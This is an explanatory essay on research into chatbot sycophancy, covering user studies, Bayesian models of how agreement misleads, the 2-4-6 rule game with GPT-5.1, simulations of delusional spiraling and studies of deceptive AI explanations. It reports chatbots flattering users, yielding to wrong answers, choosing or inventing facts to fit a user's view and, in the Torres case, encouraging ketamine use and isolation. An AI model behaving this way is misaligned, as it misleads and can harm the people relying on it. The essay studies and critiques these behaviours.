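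In the same interviews, 12 participants described everyday chatbots giving inconsistent answers to agree with the user, but only four of them were among the seven who recognised this behaviour in the experiment. Some participants blamed themselves instead. One thought they had done badly with the sycophantic chatbot because they had asked it uninformed questions, and another thought it had offered no alternatives because they hadn't asked open-ended questions.

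The participants noticed some of the difference between the chatbots. They rated the correcting chatbot higher for suggesting alternative ideas and felt that their program had improved more with it. Their ratings of the two chatbots' helpfulness and reliability did not differ significantly, but with only 24 people, the study could easily have missed a modest difference. The chatbots were also hard to compare because each participant used them on different programs. Noticing a difference is even harder for ordinary users, who often have no second assistant for comparison.

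On the other hand, these participants could see their program's accuracy scores as they worked, so they had quick evidence that the advice was not helping. The scores were far better feedback than a gas bill, yet most participants still did not suspect the chatbot of agreeing too readily.

One participant, a student, distrusted the wrong chatbot. The student was sure that the income program was not overfitting, which means matching its training data so closely that it does badly on new data. The correcting chatbot rightly said that the program was overfitting. The student ignored the advice and later rated the chatbot low on reliability, still believing that it had been mistaken.

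### Flattery gives it away

Bo and colleagues' sycophantic chatbot agreed with people but was not designed to flatter them. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2025) varied agreement and flattery separately. They had 224 people in the United States discuss self-driving cars with one of four chatbots, all running on GPT-4o. Each chatbot began with a neutral overview of benefits and risks, then asked for the participant's opinion. Two then took the participant's side and gave only supporting arguments, while the other two kept presenting both sides. In each pair, one chatbot was warm and complimentary, and the other was neutral and professional.

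Participants then used a seven-point scale to rate how authentic the chatbot seemed, partly by judging whether it was pretending in order to please its users. Sun and Wang also recorded how many participants who started with a positive or negative opinion of self-driving cars kept or strengthened it.

| Tone | What the chatbot argued | Authenticity | Kept or strengthened their opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
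| Complimentary | The participant's side | 3.55 | 67.9% |
| Complimentary | Both sides | 4.03 | 60.4% |
| Neutral | The participant's side | 4.09 | 72.9% |
| Neutral | Both sides | 3.71 | 57.1% |

Participants rated agreement with compliments the least genuine. They narrowly rated agreement without compliments the most genuine, even though that chatbot had dropped half of its opening overview as soon as it knew their opinion. The combination of tone and stance accounted for only about 2 per cent of the variation in ratings (*p* = 0.033). Sun and Wang report no statistical test for the last column, and average opinions did not change significantly.

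Participants' comments help explain the ratings. Twenty-six people who had talked to the complimentary, agreeing chatbot were sceptical of it, and one compared it to a "yes man". A 26-year-old man who had talked to the neutral, agreeing version also noticed that it was agreeing with him, but he didn't think it was programmed to. He explained its agreement by saying, "I think I was making good points". In fact, Sun and Wang had instructed it to support whichever side he took.

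This man noticed that the chatbot agreed with him but missed that it would have agreed whatever he said. To see that, he would have needed to know what it told people with the opposite opinion, which he could not learn from a single conversation.

The same distinction explains why people in some experiments seem to notice when an AI agrees only to please them. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) used participants' perceptions as one of two checks that its agreeing, neutral and challenging chatbots had behaved as intended. People can evidently tell whether a chatbot is supporting them or arguing with them. But participants in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) called a sycophantic AI objective or unbiased about as often as a non-sycophantic one, in 7 and 8 per cent of their written reflections.

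Agreement may also make people less inclined to look for faults. Sun and Wang's participants scored lower on a measure of resistance when the chatbot took their side (2.09 against 2.75). The measure combined feelings such as annoyance with reports of looking for flaws in how the chatbot presented information, among other items, so it is unclear how much of the difference was reduced scrutiny. People with lower scores tended to consider the chatbot more reliable and expert.

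Naveed and Fain's user ratings show that trust can be a poor guide. They set up four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: an ordinary one, one told to put accuracy before agreement, a mildly sycophantic one and a strongly sycophantic one. When a test user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version still had 82 per cent of its answers right at the end, compared with 60 per cent for the ordinary version, 45 per cent for the mildly sycophantic one and 9 per cent for the strongly sycophantic one.

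Separately, 200 people each used one of the versions to discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. Ratings for respect, satisfaction and trust did not differ significantly between the ordinary version and the two sycophantic ones. The accuracy-first version scored lower than all the others on respect and satisfaction, and lower than the ordinary one on trust (3.73 against 4.26 out of five).

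These people were discussing opinions, so they had little chance to see which version gave in on factual questions. They may also have disliked the accuracy-first version's tone, since the instructions changed tone as well as how much the assistant agreed. Still, anyone who used these ratings to choose an assistant that would stick to a correct answer would have rejected the version that did this best.

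### How users catch it

Some people notice when chatbots agree too readily. For *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025 on r/ChatGPT, a large Reddit forum.

Users most readily mentioned flattery as a sign, such as replies that opened with "Beautiful" or "Perfect" whatever the question. Sun and Wang's results suggest that looking for flattery catches only the crude cases. Other users ran small experiments. One who relied on ChatGPT for a start-up proposed weak business ideas on purpose, and ChatGPT supported every one. Another pretended to be a different person. Some noticed that the answer reversed when they framed a question differently, and others gave the same prompt to Claude or Gemini and got criticism where ChatGPT had offered praise.

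These experiments are more informative than looking for flattery because they show how the assistant responds when the user is wrong or takes the other side, which a single conversation does not show.

Asking "Are you sure?" is less useful, although some of Bo and colleagues' participants had tried it. A sycophantic assistant may treat the question as a sign that the user wants a different answer. In Naveed and Fain's tests, the four versions wrongly changed their answers in 4 to 15 per cent of cases after a challenge like this. If the assistant changes its answer, the user does not know whether it has found a mistake or is agreeing with their doubt.

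The Reddit posts can't show how many users detect sycophancy, because Noshin and colleagues found the posts by searching for 73 related words. That search selects people who had noticed something and could name it. Users who took an assistant's agreement at face value had nothing to complain about, so they would rarely appear.

A user who complains that an AI is too agreeable may be mistaken. One user recalled that the April release of GPT-4o had been objective and that versions after May became too agreeable. If the user meant April 2025, that is hard to reconcile with the fact that OpenAI withdrew an update that month because it was too agreeable.

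People who notice that an AI is agreeing to please them don't always resist, either. Noshin and colleagues report that users dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation often seek out affirming answers. Others try to resist and fail. One participant in Bo and colleagues' study had set ChatGPT to put honesty before validation but found that it made no difference.

### Does it help to know that an AI wrote it?

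If people judge sources badly, telling them more about the source might help. The European Union's AI Act requires labels on AI-generated content. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on 1,601 Americans. Everyone read an AI-written message about one of four policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, some were told that a human policy expert had, and some were told nothing about the author.

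The messages shifted people's support by an average of 9.7 points on a 100-point scale. The labels made no significant difference, even though 95 per cent of those who saw the AI label believed that an AI was the author. Support rose by 1.0 point less with the AI label than with the human one, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2.9 points less to 0.8 more. The difference between the AI label and no label was 0.1 points. Older participants, however, responded less well to the AI label than to the human one.

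The experiment's conditions were fairly favourable to the AI. The researchers labelled it an expert, corrected factual errors in the messages, and chose subjects on which few people hold strong views. They also collected the data in 2024, when people had less experience of AI.

Labels have had more effect in other studies. *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports that labels on posts with AI-generated images reduced belief in the posts' main claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations in two experiments. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes work by Ji and Zhang in which an AI label made health messages less persuasive, but strong arguments partly offset this effect. If that holds more widely, labels would have the least effect on well-argued answers.

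A drop in belief is an improvement only if it mainly affects false claims. According to *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, people doubt headlines with this label even when they are true. By the earlier test, the label makes readers more reluctant to accept any headline that carries it, but doesn't necessarily make them better at telling true from false. The Debrief describes a study with a worse result, in which disclosing AI involvement made correct information less credible and misinformation more credible.

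People who use a chatbot already know they are talking to an AI, so labeling it as one would add little. They would learn more from being told that the assistant was adapting its position to theirs. Sun and Wang recommend that assistants disclose this, though they didn't test whether disclosure works.

### Doubting oneself

Another safeguard might be the reader's intellectual humility, the recognition that one's knowledge is limited and one's beliefs may be wrong. Rządeczka, Wodziński and colleagues (2026), in *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation*, measured it in 99 Polish students with statements such as "My views on health may turn out to be incorrect".

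Each student then read one of three AI-written dialogues in which an assistant gave advice about exercise and mental health. One was accurate. Another made plausible but unsupported claims, for instance that exercise "detoxifies the brain". The third claimed that electromagnetic fields from muscles realign neural pathways. On average, students rated the credibility of the accurate dialogue 5.3 out of seven, the second 3.7 and the third 3.4.

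Humbler students found the two pseudoscientific dialogues less credible (correlations of −0.39 and −0.46), but humility was almost unrelated to how credible they found the accurate one (−0.04). Rządeczka and colleagues conclude that humility makes people doubt bad information without making them doubt everything, which would be an increase in sensitivity and not just a higher threshold.

The evidence that this scepticism is selective is weak. Each group had only 33 students, and the confidence intervals for the three correlations overlap considerably. A rough calculation gives a *p*-value of about 0.07 for the largest difference between the correlations, so humility might also be related to scepticism about accurate advice. Humbler students were no better at recognising that an AI had produced the dialogue, which suggests that any benefit came from judging the content.

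The students were also reading somebody else's conversation, so the AI was not endorsing anything they had said. Humility might matter more when people are judging an AI that agrees with them. Kubsch distinguishes vigilance, which stops people giving too much weight to a source, from open-minded thinking, which stops them giving too much weight to their own beliefs. When an assistant agrees with its users, they have little reason to question it unless they are willing to question their own beliefs.

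## Can agreement mislead someone who reasons correctly?

An assistant that agrees too readily can mislead even people who have no myside bias or any other bias. Someone who revises an opinion exactly as probability theory requires can still become confident of something false if they make a mistaken assumption about how the assistant chooses its answers.

### How much is a yes worth?

An assistant's agreement is evidence that the user is right only if the assistant agrees less often with people who are wrong. The likelihood ratio measures how strong this evidence is:

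likelihood ratio = P(assistant agrees | user is right) / P(assistant agrees | user is wrong)

Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability given evidence, the user should multiply his odds of being right by this number.

Suppose an assistant agrees with 95 per cent of users who are right and 60 per cent of users who are wrong. It is then about 1.6 times as likely to agree with a user who is right, so a man who was 50 per cent sure of his view should become about 61 per cent sure when the assistant agrees. If he believes that it agrees with only 15 per cent of users who are wrong, he will use a ratio of about 6.3 and become 86 per cent sure. He has calculated correctly, and he may not have wanted the assistant to agree, but he is too confident because he underestimates how often it agrees with people who are wrong.

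If he used the right rates, asking the assistant would not mislead him on average. It would agree 77.5 per cent of the time, raising his confidence to 61 per cent, and disagree the rest of the time, lowering it to 11 per cent, which averages out to the 50 per cent he started with. If he used the wrong rates, his confidence would rise to 86 per cent or fall to 6 per cent, averaging 68 per cent, although he would still be right only half the time.

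Asking again misleads him further if he treats each answer as an independent opinion. If five independent advisers with the first set of rates all agreed, he could justifiably raise his confidence from 50 to 91 per cent. But if an assistant always gives the same reply to the same question, five answers justify only 61 per cent, the same as one.

Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured such rates for personal conflicts in *Social Sycophancy*. They gave chatbots 4,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. Reddit users had found half of the posters at fault and cleared the other half. The table shows the share of each half that four of the chatbots cleared when they had to give a verdict with no explanation. The last two columns, calculated from those shares, show how sure a poster who began at 50 per cent should be, after hearing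 a chatbot's verdict, that Reddit would clear them.

| Chatbot | Cleared, not at fault | Cleared, at fault | Likelihood ratio | After being cleared | After being blamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95% | 52% | 1.8 | 65% | 9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 85% | 45% | 1.9 | 65% | 21% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 53% | 18% | 2.9 | 75% | 36% |
| Llama 3 8B | 79% | 65% | 1.2 | 55% | 38% |

Gemini's approval was the most informative because Gemini approved least readily. GPT-4o's approval was not very informative, but its criticism was, since it almost never blamed anyone Reddit had cleared. Reddit's verdicts are only the top comments on a forum with its own habits of judgment, and the models are now old.

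Newer chatbots still tell too many people that they are not at fault. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, presented 1,000 conflicts from the same forum twice each, once from either side. In its consumer app, ChatGPT-5.3 told both sides that they were not at fault in about 45 per cent of cases, compared with 43 per cent for DeepSeek, 38 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 21 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash.

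An ordinary user could hardly know these rates. When Klem and Peters put the same conflicts to the models through the interface for software developers, ChatGPT's figure fell to 20 per cent and DeepSeek's rose to 82 per cent. Most published tests use that interface, so even someone who had looked up the research could have the wrong number for the app on their phone. Models also differ a great deal. *Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a score of 12 and Grok 4.1 Fast 84 on one version of a measure of how far models defer to a user's view.

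### Examples chosen to fit

When an assistant agrees with a user, it usually offers a fact or an example in support, and the user can check whether it is true. But a true example can still mislead a user who is wrong about how the assistant chose it. One of the oldest experiments on how people test their own ideas illustrates this most clearly.

In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2-4-6 obeyed a hidden rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three numbers. He told them whether each set obeyed the rule. The rule was only that the numbers had to increase, but many people guessed something like "even numbers rising by two" and tried 8-10-12, which fitted both their guess and the real rule. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that only six people got the rule right at their first attempt, though 21 eventually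 did. Those six had tried nearly two sets that broke their own hypothesis for every one that fitted it, while the others had tried about one that broke it for every four that fitted.

Positive testing is the habit of trying cases that fit your hypothesis. Klayman and Ha pointed out in 1987 that it is often sensible. If you guess "even numbers" and the real rule is "even numbers rising by two", trying 8-2-14 gets a no, and you learn that your guess was too broad. Positive testing fails when the guess is narrower than the real rule, as it was for most of Wason's participants, because every set that fits the guess gets a yes.

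Wason's participants chose their own unhelpful tests. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, consider a user who leaves the choice of examples to a chatbot. The user has seen some data *d*₀ and gives each possible hypothesis *h* a probability *p*(*h*|*d*₀). He tells the chatbot one hypothesis, *h\**, and is more likely to name one that he finds more probable. In the model he picks it at random with exactly those probabilities. An unbiased chatbot would ignore *h\** and return an example from the world. A sycophantic one returns an example *d*₁ of the kind that *h\** would produce, drawn from *p*(*d*₁|*h\**). The user takes it for an example from the world and applies Bayes' rule:

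*p*(*h*|*d*₀,*d*₁) = *p*(*d*₁|*h*) *p*(*h*|*d*₀) / Σ*ₕ′* *p*(*d*₁|*h′*) *p*(*h′*|*d*₀)

Now take the average of this over many users who start with the same beliefs. To do that, multiply the result for each example by how often the example turns up, and add up the products. An example *d*₁ turns up with probability Σ*ₕ\** *p*(*d*₁|*h\**) *p*(*h\**|*d*₀), which covers every hypothesis a user might have named. That is the same sum as the one below the line in Bayes' rule, so the two cancel and leave

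Σ*_d*₁ *p*(*d*₁|*h*) *p*(*h*|*d*₀) = *p*(*h*|*d*₀),

because the probabilities of all the examples under any one hypothesis add up to one. The average belief is exactly what it was before anyone spoke to the chatbot. With an unbiased chatbot it would have moved towards the truth.

The cancellation has another consequence, which Batista and Griffiths don't spell out. The examples turn up exactly as often as the user would expect from an honest source, given what he believes, so nothing about them could surprise him enough to make him suspicious.

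Individual users' beliefs do shift, though, because each user keeps receiving examples that suit the hypothesis he named and counts every one as further support. If a hundred users all consider hypothesis A 70 per cent likely and hypothesis B 30 per cent likely, then by the end of a long conversation about 70 of them will be nearly certain of A and about 30 nearly certain of B. Average belief in A is still 70 per cent, but the users have lost almost all their reasonable doubts. If B is true, about 70 of them are now nearly certain of something false.

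The 2-4-6 game shows how strong the false support can be. Suppose the numbers run from 2 to 20, and the user thinks two rules equally likely: a broad one, "any even numbers", and a narrow one, "even numbers rising by two". The ten even numbers in that range form 1,000 possible triples, of which only eight rise by two, from 2-4-6 to 16-18-20. The chatbot offers 8-10-12. If it drew this triple at random from those that obey the rule, the chance of getting it was 1 in 8 under the narrow rule and 1 in 1,000 under the broad one. That likelihood ratio of 125 would raise the user's confidence in the narrow rule from 50 per cent to over 99 per cent.

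If the user knows that the chatbot picked the triple to fit his guess, the ratio is 1, because the chatbot would have picked one of the same eight triples under either rule. So 8-10-12 is not evidence for either rule, and he should stay at 50 per cent.

Content vigilance does not help him here. He can correctly verify that 8, 10 and 12 are even, rise by two and obey the rule. But he needs to know what the chatbot would have shown him if he had guessed something else, which is a matter for source vigilance.

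### The game with a real chatbot

Batista and Griffiths tried this with 557 people online, who played a short version of the game with GPT-5.1. The hidden rule was that all three numbers had to be even. Everyone saw 2-4-6, stated a hypothesis and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be correct. They did the same for two more sequences supplied by the chatbot.

The researchers gave each group a different version of the chatbot. One version chose sequences that fitted the participant's hypothesis, such as 8-10-12 for someone who had guessed "increases by two". Another chose sequences that broke it, such as 2-8-14. A third worked through a list of random even numbers regardless of the hypothesis. The fourth was ordinary GPT-5.1, told to run the game but not how to choose sequences.

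| Chatbot | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random sequences | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Sequences that broke the hypothesis | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Sequences that fitted the hypothesis | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Ordinary GPT-5.1 | 5.9% | +5.4 |

A fifth group had a version that was told to praise participants and make them feel intelligent, again with no instructions about sequences. In that group, 11.8 per cent found the rule.

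The random sequences probably worked so well because they ruled out many hypotheses at once. Only eight in a thousand random triples of even numbers up to 20 increase by two, so someone who had guessed that rule would almost certainly see it fail. A sequence chosen to disprove one guess can still fit similar ones. For example, 2-8-14 disproves "increases by two" but fits "evenly spaced" and "increasing even numbers", and participants saw only one more sequence after that.

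The results on confidence are stronger than those on discovery. People shown sequences that fit their hypothesis ended up 30 points more confident than people shown sequences that broke it, a difference far too large to be chance. The gap was nearly as wide among people who never found the rule (+10.5 against −15.8). People shown fitting sequences also found the rule less often (8.4 against 14.1 per cent), but that difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.143). Ordinary GPT-5.1 led to fewer discoveries than the sequences that broke the hypothesis, but the difference was barely significant (*p* = 0.043, one-sided). The large gap in discovery between random sequences and ordinary GPT-5.1 is very unlikely to be chance, though Batista and Griffiths had not planned that comparison.

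Dropout rates also differed between groups. In the random group, 16.1 per cent gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8 per cent of those who saw fitting sequences. People whose guesses keep failing may be more inclined to give up, which would make the random sequences look better than they were. But dropout cannot explain the whole gap. Even if 16 per cent of the random group had left without giving a hypothesis, and all of them would have failed, about 25 per cent would still have found the rule.

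Participants were also less gullible than an ideal reasoner who assumes each triple is drawn at random. That reasoner would be almost certain after one fitting sequence, while participants' confidence rose by 9.5 points after two. Their confidence may have had little room to rise. In the random group it fell by 56.8 points on average, so it must have averaged at least 56.8 at the start, and the other participants probably started at a similar level because everyone began with the same 2-4-6. Some may also have half suspected that the chatbot was choosing examples to match what they had just told it.

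### Did GPT-5.1 confirm in order to please?

Batista and Griffiths treat ordinary GPT-5.1's behaviour as sycophancy, but they also list other possible causes. One is that a model trained to continue text plausibly may continue whatever pattern the user has just described. If the user types "increasing by two", the most natural next line is 8-10-12.

There is some support for this reading in their own data. Users of the version instructed to flatter people found the rule no less often than users of the ordinary one, and if anything more often. Jhaveri and colleagues found the same preference for confirming examples when there was no user to please. They had 11 language models play Wason's game alone, proposing triples to test their own guesses. Every model proposed more triples that fitted its guess than triples that broke it. Instructions adapted from research on people, such as trying the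 opposite of the previous triple, raised the average success rate from 42 to 56 per cent.

In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested whether models defer more to a user's mistaken belief when the user will see the reply. They gave recent OpenAI and Anthropic models multiple-choice questions that the models could answer correctly, and added a user's mistaken belief about the answer. The instructions said either that the user would see the reply or that only an independent grader would. The models shifted towards the wrong answer by a similar amount in both cases, and by much more when the question attributed that answer to a credible outside source. Shapira and colleagues conclude that models treat a user's assertion as evidence and give it too much weight.

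They found no consistent evidence that the same mechanism produces flattery or excessive moral support, so their account may cover only factual questions. Training on approval may still be to blame, since it could have taught models to give users' assertions so much weight in the first place. The cause matters to anyone trying to fix the behaviour, because a model that agreed only to win approval might stop when it was unobserved. For the user, though, agreement from an assistant that goes along with 60 per cent of mistakes is equally weak evidence whatever the cause.

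### Spirals

The number game lasted about five minutes, but some people talk to a chatbot for weeks. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) begins with the case of Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness who started using a chatbot for office work. Within weeks he believed that he was trapped in a false universe, and he followed the chatbot's advice to take more ketamine and cut himself off from his family. Many people blame such cases on sycophancy. Chandra and colleagues built a simulation to test whether it could produce something similar in a person who reasons perfectly.

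The simulated user starts out 50 per cent sure of a true claim, say that vaccines are safe. In each of 100 rounds, she voices an opinion, choosing a side at random in proportion to how much she currently believes it. The chatbot then looks at two new facts, each with a 60 per cent chance of supporting the truth and a 40 per cent chance of supporting the falsehood, and reports one of them. An impartial reply reports either fact at random. A sycophantic reply reports whatever best supports the opinion she just voiced, and makes something up if necessary. Chandra and colleagues varied the share of sycophantic replies from none to all, ran 10,000 conversations at each level, and counted how often the user became at least 99 per cent sure of the falsehood.

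A user who took every reply to be impartial almost never reached false certainty with an impartial chatbot. With a fully sycophantic one, she did so in half of the conversations, because the replies contained no information about vaccines and only amplified whichever opinion she happened to voice first. Even when just 10 per cent of replies were sycophantic, false certainty was significantly more common than with no sycophancy. A chatbot that invented facts at random, regardless of her opinion, misled her less often at every level, so made-up facts were not the only cause.

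### Would true facts or a warning prevent it?

Chandra and colleagues next restricted the chatbot to true facts and let it choose which of the two to report. Fewer users became certain of the falsehood, but the number still rose with the level of sycophancy.

Each fact changes the user's odds by a factor of 1.5, so she becomes 99 per cent sure of the falsehood once she has heard 12 more facts for it than for the truth. An impartial chatbot gives her a fact for the falsehood 40 per cent of the time. A fully sycophantic chatbot has two facts and picks one that supports the opinion she voices, if it can. If she voices the false opinion, she hears a fact for the falsehood 64 per cent of the time (1 − 0.6²), because only one of the two has to support it. If she voices the true opinion, this falls to 16 per cent (0.4²), because both facts have to support the falsehood.

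While she is undecided, these two figures average 40 per cent, so she is no worse off than with an impartial chatbot. But once she is more than about 71 per cent sure of the falsehood, she hears more facts for it than against it, and each one makes her more likely to say it again. Three misleading facts at the start are enough to take her past that point. If the conversation went on long enough, these figures imply that she would become 99 per cent certain of the falsehood about 15 per cent of the time, even though everything she heard was true. With an impartial chatbot, this would happen less than 1 per cent of the time. A later paper, *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026), presents a mathematical model that also has a threshold beyond which sycophantic feedback strengthens a person's existing view.

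Chandra and colleagues then warned the user that the chatbot might be sycophantic. She knew how it would choose a sycophantic reply but not how often it would give one, so she had to estimate that while also learning about vaccines. False certainty became much rarer at every level of sycophancy. It was still more common than with an impartial chatbot when between 10 and 50 per cent of replies were sycophantic, but it declined at higher levels because the user could soon tell that a chatbot that nearly always agreed was sycophantic.

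With the two remedies combined, the warned user did better than an unwarned one, but true facts misled her more often than invented ones did. Chandra and colleagues suggest that selecting true facts leaves fewer traces for her to detect. Sycophancy now made a significant difference once it appeared in at least 20 per cent of replies.

The paper's title makes the risk to a warned user sound greater than it is. If she starts at even odds and correctly understands how the evidence reaches her, it is mathematically guaranteed that she will become 99 per cent sure of a falsehood in at most about 1 per cent of conversations, averaged over all the levels of sycophancy she considered possible. The rate can be higher at particular levels, and Chandra and colleagues point out that even 0.1 per cent of a billion users is a million people. Still, most of the harm in their simulations occurs because users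 falsely believe the chatbot is impartial.

The two simulated users are extremes. The unwarned user never becomes suspicious, even though the chatbot may support opposite opinions within minutes in the early rounds, when she often changes her mind. The doctor with the agreeable colleague would have noticed within the week. The warned user knows exactly how the chatbot works and how reliable the facts are, and she makes perfect use of every reply she has seen. A person who has merely read that chatbots can be sycophantic lacks these advantages. According to Chandra and colleagues, Torres and another man, Allan Brooks, who believed that he had made a mathematical discovery, both came to suspect their chatbots of sycophancy but continued to spiral.

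The simulated user also has no other source of information, such as a newspaper or a nurse, and each fact available to her is weak evidence. Chandra and colleagues report that the overall rates fall if she starts out leaning towards the truth, although the pattern stays the same. In *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, strong and authentic outside evidence can reverse a false belief even after the feedback has taken hold. Most people have access to such evidence, but Torres, who cut ties with his family, had moved closer to the conditions of the simulation. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) cites Batista and Griffiths' experiment as grounds for concern but reports findings that "should assuage such worries". Some other experiments find that people become more moderate.

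So the model shows that sycophancy can produce false certainty without any bias in the user, but not how often it does. Chandra and colleagues take 50 to 70 per cent of replies as a realistic level of sycophancy, based on their reading of tests by Fanous and colleagues. Batista and Griffiths note that models in the same tests went from a right answer to a wrong one in 14.7 per cent of cases, so much of the yielding did not replace a correct answer with a wrong one. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) begins to model how user and chatbot influence each other, using the chat logs of people who showed delusional thinking. This should give a better idea of how strong the feedback is in such cases.

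Both models depend on the user revealing an opinion. Without that information, a chatbot can't choose facts to suit her, so its answer depends more on the facts about vaccines than on what she thinks. The man with the gas heating told the assistant what he did and why. If he had only asked whether heating an empty house all day uses more gas than reheating it in the evening, the assistant would have had no opinion of his to agree with.

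## Does good argument get a false claim through where bare assertion would not?

The assistant in the heating example gave the man two reasons for thinking he was right, when it could have just told him that he was. Reasons usually make a claim more convincing, even a false one, but experiments differ on how much they add. It is also unclear whether people respond to what the reasons say or mainly to being given reasons at all.

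### When people weigh arguments

Richard Petty and John Cacioppo found that strong arguments persuade people more than weak ones mainly when people are willing and able to think about them. In an experiment they published with Goldman in 1981, students heard a proposal to make everyone pass an exam in their major before graduating. Strong arguments persuaded students much more than weak ones when they thought their own university might introduce the exam the following year. The strength of the arguments mattered less to students who thought the exam was ten years away, long after they would have left. Those students relied more on whether the proposal came from an expert commission or a class at a local high school.

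Many Labs 3, a large replication project, confirmed that strong arguments persuade more than weak ones, but it did not replicate a related finding that the difference is larger among people who enjoy thinking. Luttrell, Petty and Xu replicated that finding in 2017 with revised materials.

In these experiments, an argument counts as strong if people in earlier tests found it convincing when they thought about it, even if it is unsound. Thinking about an argument therefore protects people if it looks poor on reflection, but can make a false argument more persuasive if they can't see what is wrong with it.

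When little is at stake, even an empty reason can work. In an experiment that Langer, Blank and Chanowitz reported in 1978, someone asked to go ahead of people at a photocopier. When the request was to copy five pages, 60 per cent of people agreed if they heard no reason, 93 per cent if the person added "because I have to make copies", which explains nothing, and 94 per cent if the person gave a real reason, being in a rush. When the request was to copy 20 pages, the empty reason made no difference (24 per cent agreed with or without it), while the real one raised agreement to 42 per cent.

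People also tend to believe what is easy to take in. In 1999, Reber and Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read, and people judged the easy-to-read ones true slightly more often. Repeating a statement also makes it seem truer, and Fazio and colleagues found in 2015 that this happens even when the statement contradicts what people know.

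Chatbots write smoothly whether or not they are right. Liao and Sundar found that people trusted a more conversational chatbot more, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong" (described in McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). In *Countering climate misinformation with large language models* (Wang, 2026), people who used ChatGPT to evaluate claims about the climate tended to find answers richer in content more credible. That result is only a correlation, and differences between the people mattered more than the richness of the answers.

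### Adding reasons to a false verdict

*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) tested what an explanation adds to a false verdict. In the study, 1,192 Americans each rated 20 news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). An AI then gave a verdict of true or false on each one, and participants could change their ratings. About half of the verdicts were wrong. Some participants saw only the verdicts, while others also saw explanations written by GPT-3, an early language model.

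According to one false headline, Planned Parenthood, an American provider of reproductive healthcare, was holding an event called "Abort-a-Palooza". The explanation for calling it true was that the organisation would launch a national bus tour with stops in several cities, including Raleigh.

| Headline | AI's verdict | Effect of the verdict alone | Further effect of the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
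| False | "True" | +0.71 | +0.32 |
| True | "False" | −1.72 | −0.72 |

Explanations made the AI's false verdicts on headlines more than 40 per cent more effective, but most of the effect still came from the verdict alone. That makes sense when people have no strong opinion about the headlines, especially if the AI appears to be a fact-checker.

Danry and colleagues also report that people changed their ratings more after false explanations than after honest ones. The paper's title is based on this comparison, but the difference could have a less alarming cause. If people were already leaning towards the right answer, honest explanations had less room to move their ratings.

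Danry and colleagues call an explanation logically invalid if it could be true even when the verdict it supports is wrong. For example, Planned Parenthood could have launched a bus tour without calling it "Abort-a-Palooza". The assistant's explanation in the heating case is also logically invalid.

Invalid explanations were less effective than valid ones at making people believe false headlines (a coefficient of −0.35, *p* = 0.02), so people did notice some gaps between the reasons and the verdict. When the AI called true headlines false, invalid explanations were not significantly less effective, and the estimated effect was slightly in their favour. People may have leaned towards "false" whenever an explanation was invalid, whichever verdict it was given for. Scores on a standard test of people's tendency to question their first answer did not predict who would resist.

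The paper accidentally demonstrates its own subject by mislabeling a pair of explanations, even though each of the researchers had checked the explanations independently. The one it labels honest says that the black box in a plane is black because of a paint "commonly known as matte black". The one it labels deceptive says that black boxes are bright orange so that they are easier to see after a crash, which is true. The results above come from the headlines, so this error in a trivia item does not affect them.

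### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Bare assertion seems much less persuasive when people already disagree with it. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then tried to talk them out of it in a three-round conversation that took about eight minutes. The control group discussed an unrelated topic with the same model.

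In the first experiment, belief fell 16.8 points more on a 100-point scale than in the control group (95 per cent confidence interval 13.8 to 19.7). In the second, the difference was 12.3 points. Just over a quarter of the believers in the first experiment ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2.4 per cent of the control group. The effect had not faded significantly two months later. Many psychologists had thought that such beliefs met emotional needs and would therefore resist evidence.

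These exact figures are no longer reliable. *Science* published a warning about the paper in 2026, which Phelan summarises in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*. The researchers had applied their screening criteria inconsistently, and a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data in September 2026. The main analyses now cover 2,044 believers instead of 2,190, and the reduction is still about 20 per cent.

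Other researchers have obtained the same result. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch, in *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, that he and his students had reproduced it in two independent experiments. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) also found that chatbots reduce belief in health conspiracy theories, despite people seeing them as AI.

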